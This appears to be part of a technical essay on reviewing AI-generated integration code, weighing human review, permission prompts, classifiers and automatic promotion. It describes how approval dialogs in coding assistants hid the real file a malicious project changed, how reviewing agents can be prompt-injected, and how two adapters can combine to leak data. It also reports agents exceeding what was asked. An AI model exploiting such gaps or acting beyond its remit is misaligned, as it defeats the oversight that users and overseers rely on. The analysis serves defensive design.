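There is little direct evidence on whether reviewers spot security faults. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 coding sessions with AI assistants. Two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile. The other asked the assistant what else might be wrong. The remaining 12 didn't review for security or were satisfied with flawed code. Fourteen sessions are too few to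 give a reliable rate, but a reviewer of the invoice adapter could easily overlook a missing check in the same way.

### Approval without reading

Agents also ask for permission while they work, often dozens of times a day. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 users of such prompts. Only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

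Anthropic had an outside firm test 1,053 paid professional testers. Once in each session, a prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which checks each action without asking the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

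The result favours a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers were not risking their own work, which may have made them careless. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this test. Still, the setting alone does not easily explain a fall from 17% to 5% within one session.

Human review added little to the classifier. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, or 5%. Multiplying the two separate miss rates predicts that about 9.5% of dangerous commands would get past both controls. The actual figure was 10.4%, or 110 commands.

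People pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan only as a matter of taste, but they must have read at least some of it. This supports asking a reviewer for one decision about a finished adapter, based on a complete record, rather than 60 small decisions while the model generates it.

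Approval prompts also fail because they don't contain what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems that agents caused with files. User approval was involved in 105. In 80 cases, an automatic approval let the action through, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. The promotion record avoids this problem by listing effects, such as the addresses contacted and the fields sent.

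### Dialogs that misstated the change

In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported in *GhostApproval* that a malicious project could lead six coding assistants to change a sensitive file outside the project. In Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity, the approval dialog showed the name of a harmless-looking project file instead of the file that would change. Windsurf made the change before its accept and reject buttons appeared, Amazon Q Developer offered only an undo button afterwards, and Augment didn't ask for approval.

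Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. When Wiz published its report, Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged it but had not announced a fix. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that there was no evidence of real attacks.

Anthropic rejected the report as "outside our current threat model" because the user had said the folder was trustworthy and then approved the change. This division of responsibility is coherent, but it assumes that the dialog showed the user what would change. In Wiz's test, the dialog omitted the real target, although Claude Code had identified it in its recorded reasoning.

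Anthropic later told Wiz that, after an internal review, it had already shipped a warning about such files in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before the report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 in its findings, so the two accounts don't fully agree. ITPro dates the warning to around the time Wiz revealed its findings.

For the invoice adapter, the promotion program should build the review page from the quarantined files themselves, without using any description from the generator. The page should show the full destination of every file that promotion will write. Nothing should reach the production store until the reviewer has decided, because undoing a promotion can't recover a key that somebody has already copied.

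### The workload of forty adapters a week

Carefully reviewing all generated code quickly becomes a full-time job. A hypothetical company that generates 40 adapters a week, each 400 lines long, produces 16,000 lines, which take 40 hours to review at 400 lines an hour. If the company has two reviewers who can each spare ten hours, they must read twice as fast or leave half the adapters unread. If output doubles, they can properly read only a quarter of the adapters.

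| Approach | Invented assumptions | Hours a week | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read everything | 40 adapters of 400 lines | 40 | Faults that a tired reviewer overlooks |
| Smaller adapters | Shared code moves to a common library, which leaves 150 lines in each adapter | 15 | A fault in the library, which then affects every adapter |
| Permission changes only | Five minutes for each adapter | 3.3 | Harm within the permissions |
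| Approval by risk level | Two people each read 8 high-risk adapters in full, one person spends half an hour on each of 12 medium-risk ones, and 20 low-risk ones pass automatically, except that someone reads two of them as a sample | 24 | Adapters at the wrong level |

Smaller adapters are the best place to start, because they save time without leaving code unread. Much of a 400-line adapter handles login, retries and error messages, which every adapter needs. A team can review that code once and put it on the allowlist as an internal package. Some experimental evidence also supports simpler code. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted more wrong changes when the code was more complex. Labelling the code as AI-generated had no clear effect.

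Generators tend to write longer changes, which makes this remedy harder to apply. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes had about 56% more changed lines than comparable ones. The request for an adapter can set a maximum length, and the promotion program can reject anything longer.

Reviewing only the permission changes takes very little time. This approach relies on software to enforce the permissions, so the reviewer only has to decide whether they are reasonable. It suits a new version of an approved adapter that keeps the same two addresses and four fields. It is too weak for a first version, because an adapter can post every invoice twice without breaking a permission. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions and still did more than anyone had asked.

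Risk levels let reviewers spend the most time on code where a mistake would do the most harm. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitoring the code that people no longer read. If reviewers choose the level themselves when they are busy, they will rate too many adapters low-risk. A program should therefore set the level from each adapter's written permissions. Any adapter that handles personal data or can post to the ledger, including the invoice adapter, would always be high-risk.

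### Automatic promotion of low-risk adapters

The argument for automatic promotion is that a tired person adds little and delays useful work. Anthropic's test supports this for single commands, and its analysis of real sessions gives weaker support. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work may explain some of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

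*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers. It concedes that a generator and a reviewer from the same model family may miss the same flaws, and that a reviewing agent is vulnerable to prompt injection. To reduce missed defects, it proposes requiring several different agents to agree before a change passes, which helps only to the extent that the agents make different errors.

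Automated review has also performed badly in some tests. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's review tool often missed serious vulnerabilities and commented mainly on minor matters such as style and spelling. The result is a year old and concerns one product, so it is little evidence about the best current reviewers. Still, it shows why a company shouldn't assume that a review tool that produces comments also finds security faults.

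*Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) describes automatic promotion in a customer-support system at Adobe. The agent writes a new tool, and software tests it in a sandbox without a network connection. If the tests pass, the tool becomes available at once, and administrators can withdraw it within a set period. User ratings of one to five stars then help decide whether the change stays.

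Costa reports large gains in speed, but they come from one operator's support tickets and don't measure security. Star ratings, like revert rates, can miss security failures, since a customer who gets a quick answer has no way to notice a leaked key. Letting an administrator veto a tool later is also a poor substitute for prior approval if the tool holds live credentials, because the tool can do damage before the administrator reviews it. Costa recommends further controls for production, including quarantine for tools that fail their tests and explicit confirmation before a tool changes an outside system.

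Attackers will also aim for whatever passes automatically. Two harmless-looking adapters can together leak customer records if one copies the records to a shared folder and the other sends that folder's contents to a partner. The program that sets the risk level therefore has to account for what other adapters can do with the same data.

Automatic promotion is defensible for an adapter that reads public exchange rates from one address and writes them to one internal table, if it adds no new packages, produces no scanner findings and holds no key that works anywhere else. The usual limited release and expiry should still apply.

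Reading a sample of two low-risk adapters a week lets the company estimate how often the automatic route goes wrong, but it can't be relied on to stop a particular harmful adapter. If one of a week's 20 low-risk adapters is harmful, the sample has a 10% chance of including it. After a year, the company will have read 104 adapters. Even if the readers found no harmful ones and missed none, the true share of harmful adapters could still be nearly 3%.
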